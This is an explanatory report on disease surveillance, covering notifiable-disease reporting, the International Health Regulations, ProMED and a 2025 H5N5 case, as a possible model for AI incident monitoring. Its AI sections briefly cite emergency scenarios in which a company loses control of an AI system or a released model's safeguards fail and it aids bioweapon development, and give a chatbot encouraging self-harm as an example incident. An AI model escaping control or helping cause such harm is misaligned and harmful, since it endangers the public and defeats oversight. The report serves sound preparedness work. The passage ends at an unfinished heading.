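# Disease surveillance as a model for AI incident reporting and early warning

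## What is disease surveillance, and who proposes it as a model for AI?

Public health surveillance is the continuing collection, analysis and sharing of health data to guide action. It includes a doctor reporting a measles case to the local health department, and an official calling the district hospital to check a newspaper story about unexplained deaths. Artificial intelligence has no system as well established. AI products sometimes do harm, a few laws require companies to report some of it, and volunteers and researchers collect press stories about the rest. Several writers on AI policy want governments to monitor the technology more systematically, and some have looked to epidemiology for a method.

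Governments required reports of disease long before this was called surveillance. In 1741 the colony of Rhode Island passed an act that made tavern keepers report contagious disease among their patrons, and two years later it required reports of smallpox, yellow fever and cholera, as Thacker, Qualters and Lee recount in *Public Health Surveillance in the United States*. Health officials now call a disease "notifiable" if clinicians or laboratories must by law report it to a health authority. "Surveillance" long meant only watching individual people who had come into contact with a dangerous infection, so that officials could quarantine them at the first symptoms.

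In *The surveillance of communicable diseases of national importance* (1963), Alexander Langmuir, chief epidemiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, then the Communicable Disease Center), shifted the meaning of "surveillance" from watching individuals to watching diseases. Choi (2012), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Health Surveillance*, quotes his definition, "the continued watchfulness over the distribution and trends of incidence", where incidence means new cases. Langmuir called for this to be based on systematically gathering and evaluating reports of illness and death, along with any other relevant data. His examples were malaria, polio, influenza and hepatitis.

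Langmuir insisted that the results go back to everyone who had contributed reports and to everyone else who needed to know. He did not make surveillance staff directly responsible for controlling the disease, so under his definition a surveillance system can do its whole job even if nobody stops the outbreak. The World Health Organization's (WHO) 1966 definition did include control activities, according to *A Population Health Surveillance Theory*.

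Both versions are meant to guide action, though. Lee and Thacker (2011), in *The Cornerstone of Public Health Practice*, treat "information for action" as the last defining step of any surveillance system, and a 1986 CDC plan likewise made the use of the data in prevention and control the final step. The standard example is from 1955. A new polio vaccine had just gone into national use in the United States when polio cases began to appear among people connected with it, and the Surgeon General halted the programme. Within days, Langmuir's team had every state and territory sending daily reports. Within weeks, according to Thacker and colleagues, investigators had traced the problem to a single manufacturer, and vaccination resumed within months. This episode is a better comparison for AI than most outbreaks are, because a company's product caused the harm.

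### How health authorities find out

WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014), a guide for national authorities, describes two main channels of information. One is indicator-based surveillance, the routine collection of structured data on known conditions from known reporters, most of them medical. In the United States, for example, a doctor who diagnoses hepatitis A reports it, and the report passes through the county and state health departments to the CDC. In some states a public health nurse promptly investigates every case and refers the patient's contacts for preventive treatment. Indicator-based surveillance depends on case definitions, the written criteria for deciding whether an illness counts, which often grade cases as suspected, probable or confirmed. It is designed to find listed conditions, and WHO warns that it may miss a new pathogen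 altogether and that its data often arrive late or incomplete.

Event-based surveillance starts from unstructured information, such as press reports, social media, rumours or a call from a worried teacher. For example, a local radio station might report that dozens of guests fell ill after a wedding. Staff first discard duplicates and irrelevant reports. WHO calls any remaining report that might represent an acute risk to health a "signal". Staff then check with the source, find another source or send someone to look, and only a verified signal becomes an "event". If staff assess the risk and find that the event calls for intervention, it becomes an "alert". ProMED, an online network for outbreak reports, is a well-known informal channel for event-based surveillance.

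A sentinel site is a chosen reporter, such as a clinic or laboratory, that collects data systematically on behalf of a larger population. Influenza is a common example, because no authority could count every person with a fever. Under Oregon Health Authority's *ILINet Sentinel Provider Surveillance*, participating practices report each week how many patients they saw and how many had an influenza-like illness. California uses a simple definition of the illness: a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough or sore throat. According to the California Department of Public Health's *Sentinel Provider Program*, the work usually takes less than 15 minutes a week, and the clinics also send swabs from selected patients to a state laboratory.

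Those reports also include the total number of patients, the denominator needed to calculate the share with flu-like illness. Forty flu-like patients are 20 percent of 200 patients but only 2 percent of 2,000. For AI, the corresponding figure is exposure, meaning the number of people, uses or miles in which harm could have occurred.

### How to tell whether a system works

*Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, the CDC's 2001 guidance by German, Lee and colleagues, sets out the usual measures of performance. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, though the term can also refer to its ability to detect outbreaks. Positive predictive value is the share of reported cases that are real. If 200 people in a county catch a disease and the health department receives 120 reports, 90 of them correct, the sensitivity is 90/200, or 45%, and the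 positive predictive value is 90/120, or 75%.

Improving one of the two tends to worsen the other. A looser case definition catches more true cases but also lets in more false ones, and each false one takes up an investigator's time. German and colleagues point out that a system with low sensitivity can still show a trend, provided it keeps missing about the same share of cases. The trend can mislead if that share changes, for instance because a disease is suddenly in the news and doctors look harder for it. Investigators of an apparent outbreak therefore often begin by asking whether the reporting has changed. Anyone inferring a trend from press stories about AI has to ask the same question.

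Timeliness is measured by the delay between any two steps, such as onset, diagnosis, report and response. One evaluation of surveillance for *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, found that a typical case reached health officials 11 days after the first symptoms. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people, so even an accurate count might have come too late to help stop the spread.

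Finding cases quickly matters less where damage builds up slowly. German and colleagues give the example of children who have raised levels of lead in their blood but no visible illness. Here the useful information is about the exposure, and officials can trace and remove the source of the lead before a child falls ill. Public health surveillance already covers hazards that have not yet made anyone ill. WHO's list of early-warning sources, for example, includes water quality and the density of disease-carrying insects.

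Disease surveillance has flaws. When the CDC surveyed its own scientists and managers in 2009, only a third of the 434 who responded agreed that the agency analysed and circulated surveillance data promptly.

### The terms on the AI side

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a driverless car hits a pedestrian, or a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a safety driver grabs the wheel in time. Only some definitions of "incident" include near misses.

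A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Developers and government institutes run these tests to find dangerous abilities before they cause harm. A test might check whether a model can find unknown flaws in software, or give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It involves no victim or case, so its closest equivalent in public health is testing a water sample.

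### Who has drawn the comparison

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) was an early call for governments to monitor AI systematically. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They argued that technical advances such as facial recognition and deepfakes kept taking governments by surprise, and that convening experts each time was too slow. In 2018, researchers had tested several commercial face-analysis systems and found that they performed unevenly across gender and skin type. The US standards agency NIST examined more than a hundred systems the following year. Whittlestone and Clark wanted this kind of testing to be continuous rather than occasional. They also proposed that governments track cases of harm nationally and monitor where developers were using large amounts of computing power, as an early sign of who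 was about to build a highly capable system.

Whittlestone and Clark base their proposal on inflation statistics and traffic counts rather than disease surveillance. They mention only in passing that COVID-19 had shown how much policy depends on basic medical data. Their proposal also gives governments less access than a health department has. Governments would test what any ordinary customer could buy, with no privileged access to a company's internal technology. That was reasonable if new technologies would first appear in public research, as Whittlestone and Clark expected. This approach is much less useful when a frontier developer uses a model only in-house.

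Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) start from that harder problem in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, working through three hypothetical emergencies for the US government. In the first, a company uses AI to speed up its own research and loses control of the resulting system. In the second, a foreign state steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In the third, the safeguards on a publicly released model fail, and it helps people develop biological weapons. Company employees are among the first to see the danger in the first and third scenarios, so the paper proposes regular government interviews with staff, a hotline for whistleblowers, and inspectors inside the companies. It also proposes formal reporting by companies, capability evaluations by government institutes, and monitoring of the forums and newsletters where people discuss AI breakthroughs.

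Public health has only a small part in the argument. Pandemic preparedness appears alongside counter-terrorism and cybersecurity as a field that plans for threats of uncertain timing. Wasil and colleagues propose an AI emergency unit that could draw on the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. They borrow the idea of inspectors from nuclear safety, and the idea of interviews from nuclear safety and aviation. So although both papers belong to the history of AI monitoring, neither is evidence that disease surveillance in particular is the right model.

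Wasil and colleagues noticed a gap in AI reporting rules that an epidemiologist would recognize. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required certain developers to share the results of their safety tests. But a developer that discovered a dangerous ability in some other way while building a model had no duty to report it. The order tied reporting to testing rather than to the danger itself, as if doctors had to report only the infections they found at scheduled check-ups.

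Two papers make the comparison explicit. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, note that health agencies have long had to act on late, incomplete and publicity-driven data. They borrow exposure denominators, corrections for reporting delay, and the practice of sorting an outbreak into phases. For AI harms, these phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, compare AI systems to pathogens. They argue that both reach populations of unknown size through exposures that are hard to measure, and that reporting is incomplete for both. They borrow standard case definitions from epidemiology, along with the rule that analysts must estimate exposure separately from the rate of harm.

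The two papers are not independent of each other, since Simon Mylius, Peter Slattery and Sean McGregor co-wrote both, and both came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce. They also use only part of the system Langmuir described. They adopt epidemiologists' methods for interpreting poor data, because good data on AI harm mostly do not exist. AI also differs from a pathogen in how exposure can be measured. Nobody records a virus's encounters with its hosts, but a company that runs a chatbot can count its users and their conversations, so exposure to AI is often hard to measure only for people outside the company.

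### Three claims that need separate tests

"Disease surveillance for AI" can mean several proposals, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The most familiar proposal is that AI needs a legal duty to notify, which would set out who must report which events, to whom and how fast. This corresponds to indicator-based surveillance and includes the formal reporting that Wasil and colleagues describe. Its success depends on whether the people under the duty can recognise a case and are willing to report it. A doctor who reports hepatitis is usually reporting someone else's illness, whereas an AI company would be reporting a fault in its own product. The company's position is closer to that of the Rhode Island tavern keeper, who stood to lose customers by reporting.

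A different claim is that AI needs informal detection, in which people search news, online forums and tips from insiders, then check what they find. The people who run the databases both 2026 papers draw on already do some of this searching, but checking is harder. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on serious health events, WHO can ask a state to verify a report from its territory, and the state must answer within a limited time. People who run a public database have no similar right to an answer when they pick up a rumour about a company's unreleased model.

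The last claim is that AI hazards need monitoring, through capability evaluations or tracking computing power, so that a warning comes before there is any incident to report. Blood lead monitoring is an encouraging precedent. But officials can act on a lead reading because they know a good deal about how lead affects children, and it is far less settled how well a capability evaluation score predicts later harm.

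## How does a case of notifiable disease become an international alert?

In the United States, doctors report cases to the health department, which reports them to CDC. If the event could matter abroad, the national government also tells WHO. The first known human infection with influenza A(H5N5), a bird flu virus, was reported at every step, up to WHO, in November 2025. *Fatal Human Case of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N5)*, by Kibiger, Oltean and colleagues, reconstructs the case day by day.

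### From the patient to the state laboratory

The patient, who was at least 65 and had a history of lymphoma, lived in rural Grays Harbor County in Washington State and looked after about 55 ducks and chickens. In late October the patient developed a fever, cough and diarrhoea. The next day a hospital emergency department tested a nasal swab for influenza, which was negative, and sent the patient home without a diagnosis. The patient returned with pneumonia on day 10 and was put on a ventilator in a second hospital on day 12. Two more swabs were negative.

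On day 15 the patient moved to a third hospital, where doctors took fluid from deep in the lungs as well as a new nasal swab. Both tested positive for influenza A. An infectious disease specialist who knew about the birds suspected avian influenza. On day 18 the University of Washington's laboratory identified the virus as H5, a group of bird flu viruses, and the local health department heard about it. The state's public health laboratory confirmed the result on day 20. King County's *First Human Case of Influenza A(H5N5) Virus Infection Confirmed in Washington State* (2025) dates that confirmation to 13 November. Sequencing at the university identified the exact subtype a day later. The patient died on 21 November.

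The patient had been ill for 18 days before any health authority knew. Kibiger and colleagues attribute the late report to the negative swabs and do not describe anyone withholding a result. A stricter reporting law would probably have made little difference, because until day 18 nobody knew there was a notifiable disease to report. Because of the delay, hospital staff took precautions inconsistently, and officials later had to follow up about 135 exposed people, 124 of them health workers. None of the exposed people tested positive.

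On day 21, soon after the report, agriculture officials tested the flock and found faint traces of H5 virus in ducks that looked healthy. A cull followed the next day. Sediment from one of the birds' watering basins contained H5N5. Monitoring of wild birds had not found this strain on the Pacific migration route, so the region's first sign of it was a patient in intensive care. While the patient was still in hospital, the Washington State Department of Health (2025) sent clinicians an alert that named the backyard flock or wild birds as the most likely source. Langmuir had insisted on this kind of feedback to the people who report cases.

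### Who must report

The CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* distinguishes "case reporting", in which a doctor, hospital or laboratory informs the health department, from "case notification", in which the health department sends the CDC data without the patient's name. Reporting is required only by state and local laws and regulations, according to the CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*, and notifying the CDC is voluntary.

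The CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, an association of health department epidemiologists, review the national list of notifiable diseases every year. According to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*, members of either body can propose a disease in a written position statement, and state and local health departments vote on it at the council's annual meeting. Sixty jurisdictions send in data. *Candida auris*, a fungus, joined the list in 2019 and COVID-19 in April 2020, months after the first American case. Doctors are required to report a disease on the national list only if their state or locality includes it in its own rules.

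The table sets these duties beside the dates in the Washington case.

| Step | Who acts | Legal duty to report? | Washington case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking care | Patient | No | Day 1 |
| Identifying the virus as H5 | Clinicians and laboratory | No, there is nothing to report yet | Day 18 |
| Telling the health department | Clinician, hospital or laboratory | Yes, under state or local law | Day 18 |
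| Telling the CDC | Health department | No, voluntary | By day 22 |
| Telling WHO | National government | Yes, under the International Health Regulations | Day 22 |

The federal government must therefore promptly notify WHO of events that it may learn about only because a state chose to report them. The arrangement worked in this case. WHO received notice on 15 November, four days before the patient's sample reached the CDC, according to WHO's *Avian Influenza A(H5N5)* (2025).

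### When a country must tell WHO

The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind 196 countries. Each must designate a National IHR Focal Point, an office that exchanges information with WHO. Article 6, reprinted with the latest amendments in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), requires a state to notify WHO, within 24 hours of its assessment, of any event in its territory that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk and may need a coordinated response.

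The International Health Regulations give national authorities up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report after it reaches them, and another 24 hours to notify WHO if the event could be an international emergency. Neither limit covers the time a hospital takes to diagnose a patient, so a country can meet both and still notify WHO weeks after the first symptoms.

For a new type of human influenza, WHO expects notice within 24 hours of a laboratory-confirmed case. The Washington notice came two days after the state laboratory's result. Whether it was late depends on which confirmation or assessment began the 24-hour period. The UK government's protocol for its focal point is more explicit. Officials get sign-off from the health ministry and notify WHO within 24 hours of confirmation. They may also discuss a listed disease with WHO if they strongly suspect it but cannot yet confirm it.

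Annex 2 of the Regulations, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, sets out which events qualify. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype is always notifiable. For anything else of possible international concern, including an event with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
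2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

The state must notify if officials answer "yes" to at least two of the questions. If they answer "yes" to fewer, the state need not notify yet, but officials should reassess if they learn more. Officials must always ask the questions about certain diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola.

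Officials could skip the questions in the Washington case because H5N5 was a new subtype in humans. WHO wants to be told about anyone infected with such a virus, even a person without symptoms. If new influenza subtypes had not been on the always-notifiable list, officials would have had to answer the questions. The event was unexpected, since nobody had recorded a human case before. International spread would have been hard to argue, because investigators found no infected contacts and the virus does not pass easily between people. WHO advised against any travel or trade restrictions. The decision would then have depended on whether one severe illness, in a patient with other medical conditions, counted as a serious public health impact, and reasonable officials could have disagreed. The list avoids such disagreements, but only for diseases that someone has thought to include.

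The answers can also change as an outbreak develops. A cholera outbreak in a district that has cholera every year might be serious without meeting any of the other criteria. If cases then appear beside a busy border crossing, the risk of international spread adds the second "yes".

WHO may also learn of an event before the state reports it, since the Regulations let it use unofficial sources. When WHO asks the state to verify the information, the state has 24 hours under Article 10 to give an initial reply. WHO also offers to help assess the risk, and if the state declines, WHO can tell other countries what it knows.

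A notification does not automatically become a public warning. Under Article 11, WHO generally does not share it with other states until certain conditions apply, such as when its Director-General formally declares an international emergency. WHO published an account of the Washington case on 5 December 2025, 20 days after the notification, and rated the overall public health risk from H5 viruses as low.

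### What changed in September 2025

Countries agreed amendments to the Regulations in June 2024. The amended text took effect on 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 states, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The 24-hour limit and the four questions did not change. Annex 2 now specifically lists clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause among the events that officials must assess with those questions. The older wording already covered unknown causes in general, and a cluster of unexplained pneumonia is still not automatically notifiable.

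Two one-word changes may matter as much. A state with too little information to answer the questions "should" now keep WHO advised and consult it, where the old text used "may". The same change applies to WHO sharing information with other countries when a state refuses its help and the risk is great enough. Both changes favour sharing information earlier, though "should" is still weaker than the "shall" that governs notification.

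The amendments add no penalty for a government that fails to report. They set up a committee of member states to promote compliance, but its terms describe it as "non-punitive". The NUS Centre for International Law (2024) notes that the text leaves out tougher accountability mechanisms, which some commentators may have wanted. The amendments also omit provisions on sharing the genetic sequences of pathogens, which remain contentious between richer and poorer countries.

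The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, as CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) records, about two months after the H5N5 notification. President Trump's withdrawal order had already declared that actions to implement the amendments would not bind the country, according to Mexico Business News' *World Health Organization Responds to US Withdrawal Notification*. Leaving WHO does not necessarily mean leaving the Regulations, since the Holy See and Liechtenstein are parties without being WHO members. But it is less clear than it was in 2025 that the United States would be legally required to report its next case to WHO.

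### How many cases nobody counts

The Washington patient was so ill that doctors kept testing. Most people with an infection never get that far, and the losses at each step multiply. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 people fall ill:

- 20% seek care, which leaves 200.
- Doctors take a sample from 25% of those, which leaves 50.
- The test detects 80% of the infections, which leaves 40.
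- Laboratories or doctors report 80% of the positive results, which leaves 32.

The health department counts 32 of every 1,000 illnesses, or 3.2%, so an analyst would have to multiply the count by about 31 to get the true figure. Perfect compliance with the reporting law would raise the count only from 32 to 40. If doctors took samples from half of their patients instead of a quarter, the count would rise from 32 to 64, even though no more people were ill.

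Surveillance can miss most infections. CDC's *Lesson 5*, part of a training course, follows 100 *Shigella* infections using surveillance data from 1975. Of these, 76 caused symptoms and 28 led to a doctor's visit, but doctors took cultures from only 9. Seven cultures were positive, and 6 cases were reported to the local health department. Reports took 11 days from the first symptoms to reach that department and 29 days to reach the CDC.

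The share of cases that get reported varies enormously between diseases. *Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed 33 studies conducted between 1970 and 1999. Completeness ranged from 9% to 99%, and varied more by disease than by any other factor. It averaged 79% for AIDS, sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis as a group, and 49% for all other diseases. According to the CDC's course, close to 100% of diagnosed cases are reported for rare and frightening diseases such as plague, rabies and botulism. The legal duty to report is broadly similar across these diseases, so the differences must come largely from how seriously doctors and health departments take each one.

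The CDC's work on food poisoning is a good example of how to estimate what surveillance has missed. Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, started from 41,930 laboratory-confirmed *Salmonella* infections a year, leaving out typhoid. They projected this national figure from ten sites where surveillance is active, and assumed that those sites missed no confirmed infection. To allow for infections that no laboratory had confirmed, they multiplied by 29.3:

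41,930 × 29.3 ≈ 1.23 million infections

Subtracting infections caught abroad (11%) and those that did not come from food (6% of the rest) leaves an estimated 1.03 million illnesses a year, with a 90% credible interval from roughly 645,000 to 1.68 million.

The multiplier came partly from surveys that asked members of the public about recent diarrhoea. Among people with bloody diarrhoea, 35% had sought care and 36% of those had given a stool sample, or about 13% overall. For people without blood in the stool, the figures were 18% and 19%, or about 3% overall. Laboratory counts therefore heavily overrepresent severe cases, and a death rate calculated from those counts would be too high. Multipliers vary by pathogen for the same reason. Most patients with confirmed *Listeria* infections are hospitalised, and the multiplier is only 2.1. For *Vibrio parahaemolyticus*, a shellfish-borne bacterium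 that usually causes milder illness, it is 142.

Scallan and colleagues treated failure to report as a much smaller problem. For surveillance systems that rely on others to send in results, they multiplied counts of bacterial infections by just 1.1, which implies that about nine in ten confirmed cases are reported. That is much higher than the 49% average Doyle and colleagues found for most diseases, though the two figures are not directly comparable because Scallan and colleagues counted only laboratory-confirmed infections and used more recent data. Still, most missed *Salmonella* cases are lost before the reporting law applies.

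*Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) updates the *Salmonella* multiplier to about 39 and estimates that people acquire 1.28 million foodborne *Salmonella* illnesses in the country each year. The rise from 29 to 39 does not show that surveillance got worse, because the researchers also changed how they estimated care-seeking. Both estimates relied on asking people who had never become a case, since the missing illnesses do not appear in the reports. To estimate a multiplier for AI incidents, someone would need to survey users about harms they had never reported.

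### The 7-1-7 target

Speed matters more than completeness in reporting a new outbreak. In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, and colleagues proposed a target called 7-1-7, which calls for health systems to detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days of notification. WHO included the target in the programme of work it published in 2025, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*.

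For a disease not normally present, timing starts when the first known patient develops symptoms. The detection date is when anyone first records the event, and the notification date is when it is first reported to a public health authority responsible for acting on it. That authority is usually a domestic one, so a country can meet the one-day target without WHO having been told. The response counts as complete only when officials have carried out all the applicable actions on a list of seven. These include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients properly and informing the affected community.

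If the laboratory's identification of H5 counts as the detection, the Washington case missed the first target by 11 days and met the second on the same day.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials reconstructed the dates from their records.

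| Target | Events that met it | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 22 of 41 (54%) | 6 days | 157 days |
| Notification within 1 day | 29 of 41 (71%) | 0 days | 24 days |
| Early response within 7 days | 20 of 41 (49%) | 8 days | 72 days |
| All three | 11 of 41 (27%) | – | – |

The medians are respectable, but nearly three-quarters of the events missed at least one target. Six of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met all three targets, compared with none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, even though measles and polio are among the most familiar diseases in public health.

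The study was retrospective, the countries chose which events to include, and officials judged their own systems. Bochner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results look better than they were. Bochner and two of his co-authors had also helped to propose the target. Any study of this kind also omits outbreaks that nobody ever detected, so the true share detected within a week must be lower than the share in the records.

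The officials also listed the obstacles they had faced. The most common obstacle to detection, accounting for 12 of 41, was that health workers did not know the disease well enough or did not suspect it. For notification, 7 of 32 obstacles were failures to report, in which somebody had detected the event but had not told the responsible authority. Training would help with the first problem, and a legal duty to report is aimed at the second, though Bochner and colleagues' figures do not show how many of those failures were deliberate.

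Later results from Cambodia are better overall. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* covers 58 events there between January 2023 and July 2025, and 48% of them met all three targets. Officials met the notification target in 88% of events and the response target in 86%, but only 62% of events were detected within seven days.

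## What have ProMED and other informal networks caught that official reporting missed?

Informal networks let news of an outbreak skip some of the steps in official reporting. The best known, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases (ProMED), began in 1994 as an email list with 40 subscribers and had more than 20,000 in over 160 countries by 2001 (Woodall and Calisher, *ProMED-mail*, 2001).

### How ProMED works

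Anyone can send ProMED a report, even anonymously. Most reports are press articles, according to *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance* (Hartley, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), and the rest include local observers' accounts and official reports. Since 2007, ProMED has also used software to search the web for relevant stories, as *Infectious disease outbreaks among forcibly displaced persons* describes.

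Moderators then screen the reports. They are specialists in fields such as virology, veterinary medicine and plant disease, and they receive a small stipend. They edit the reports they think are worth publishing and often add comments, for example on earlier outbreaks nearby. The posts are then emailed to subscribers and published on the website.

ProMED posts do not need laboratory confirmation. When moderators cannot tell what is happening, they publish a "request for information" and hope that a reader knows more. On 3 October 2026, ProMED's *Protecting Global Health, One Alert at a Time* listed a request about farmed fish and wild marine life dying of an unknown cause on the coast of Vietnam.

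### SARS, MERS and COVID-19

ProMED says it was the first to report outbreaks including SARS, MERS and COVID-19. Its lead over official sources varied widely.

On 10 February 2003 ProMED published a question from Stephen Cunnion, a retired US Navy epidemiologist. A contact had sent him a rumour from a teachers' chat room that people were dying and hospitals had closed in Guangzhou, in southern China, and he asked whether anyone knew more. The next day the Chinese health ministry told WHO about 300 cases and 5 deaths from the disease later named SARS. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, the ministry later acknowledged that the outbreak dated back to 16 November 2002. ProMED's subscribers heard about it a day before WHO received the official report, but almost three months after the outbreak began.

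In 2012 ProMED published information about MERS that no government had given to other countries. That June, a 60-year-old man had died of pneumonia and kidney failure in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Ali Mohamed Zaki, a virologist at the hospital, grew a virus from the patient's sputum and sent a sample to the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, which helped identify it as a new coronavirus. ProMED published Zaki's report on 20 September. Doctors in London, who were then treating a man from Qatar for an unexplained respiratory illness, could use the report at once. British scientists tested the man for the new virus and found a close match, and the UK notified WHO within two days of the post.

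ProMED's lead over official reporting of COVID-19 was hours at most. Late on 30 December 2019, Marjorie Pollack, a ProMED moderator in New York, posted a request for information about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Long-running ProMED email service for alerting world to disease outbreaks* (2023), which reprints a report from *Science*, describes her email as the first news of the pandemic and contrasts it with news from a government. But her post relied on Chinese media coverage of an urgent notice, leaked online, that Wuhan's health commission had sent to hospitals. The commission published a statement on 31 December.

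In all three cases, somebody in the affected city already knew that people were ill, and ProMED let the news bypass official channels. ProMED also depended on people who knew what to do with such news. The SARS rumour came from a chat room for teachers and reached the right readers because an epidemiologist recognised that it might matter and knew where to ask.

The MERS post was the most useful of the three because a laboratory had already identified the virus. Nobody could test for SARS in February 2003 because laboratories did not identify the coronavirus until March. Chinese officials at first blamed chlamydia, a type of bacteria. Many events reported on ProMED are never diagnosed. *Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* (Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues, 2020) found that only 34% of the 371 events ProMED first classified as undiagnosed between 2007 and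 2018 later received a diagnosis.

Laboratory delays can also use up the time an early report gains. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* suggests that testing samples from California more urgently could have brought the global alert for the 2009 swine flu pandemic forward by about a week. That would probably still have been too late to contain the virus, which had already spread through Mexico and the United States. Rumours about AI are harder still to confirm. Zaki could post a sample to Rotterdam, but someone who hears that a company's unreleased model behaves dangerously usually has nothing to send to an outside tester.

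### Networks that screen the news

ProMED relies heavily on its readers. Other networks start with software that collects news automatically, and they differ in how much they leave to human analysts.

The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which the Canadian government has run since 1997, retrieves and sorts online news in nine languages. Analysts then decide what is relevant. WHO was an early user, and Woodall, in *State of Global Outbreak Reporting on the Internet* (1999), credited GPHIN with helping WHO report outbreaks faster. HealthMap, which researchers in Boston started in 2006, is largely automated and covers 15 languages, according to *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016). It puts news, official alerts and ProMED posts on a public map.

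WHO has led a third system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), since 2017. EIOS pools the output of several networks, including HealthMap, and removes duplicates, as Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) explain in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*. Analysts at WHO and in national health agencies then read what is left.

The Wuhan outbreak shows what the analysts add. HealthMap's software sent an automated alert less than an hour before Pollack's post, but rated its seriousness only three out of five. Pollack had spent the evening looking for a second source, and her post gave readers much more information.

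Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets WHO use unofficial sources. WHO must assess such reports, inform the state where the event is supposedly happening, and try to obtain verification before acting on them. It must also tell states where the information came from, unless keeping the source confidential is "duly justified". The same article requires a state that learns of a risk outside its territory, for instance because an infected traveller has arrived, to tell WHO within 24 hours if the disease could spread internationally.

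EIOS picked up the ProMED post about Wuhan on 31 December, the same day WHO's office in China found the health commission's statement. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, although the Regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. If a state accepts help at this point, WHO can send specialists through its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network.

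### How much earlier do informal sources report?

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) was the first worldwide measurement of detection delays. It took outbreaks from WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* between 1996 and 2009 and compared each one's estimated start with the earliest evidence that anyone had discovered it or told the public. For the 281 outbreaks that qualified, the median delay was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication.

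Both delays shortened over the period. The chance that an undiscovered outbreak would be discovered on any given day rose by an average of 7.3% a year, and the equivalent chance for public communication rose by 6.2% a year. But when Chan and colleagues looked at each region separately, only the Western Pacific showed a statistically significant improvement in discovery.

The study counted whichever source came first, official or not, so it does not show that informal networks caused the improvement. Kluberg and colleagues later extended the data to 2014 and found that progress had slowed. They also tested whether the revised International Health Regulations, in force since June 2007, explained the gains. Outbreaks came to light faster after that date, but the contrast was sharper when they divided the data at June 2005, so the improvement had probably begun before the new rules took effect.

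Their data also show that news of an outbreak typically became public before official confirmation. The median outbreak became public after 32 days, was confirmed by a laboratory after 36 and appeared in WHO's bulletin after 49.

*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) compared nongovernmental and government sources, again using WHO's bulletins. Of 266 outbreaks, 103 (39%) first became public through a nongovernmental source, such as the press. These took a median of 23 days to become public, compared with 33 days for outbreaks that a government source announced first.

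A ten-day lead would be valuable, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Mondor and colleagues think their sample was too small to establish a real effect. But after they adjusted for region and for whether the outbreak came before or after SARS, the nongovernmental delay was only about 5% shorter, and the data were compatible with anything from 23% shorter to 18% longer. Governments also got significantly faster over the period. The researchers found that official sources were first in 61% of outbreaks, which is more notable because several of them worked for ProMED or HealthMap.

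All these studies start from outbreaks that WHO eventually published, so they leave out every false report and any real outbreak that ProMED reported but no government confirmed. Informal networks may be most valuable for catching those unconfirmed outbreaks.

An earlier warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. One of Chan's co-authors said in MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge* that median discovery time had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008, but that there was still no evidence that faster detection improved outcomes.

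### How many alerts are false

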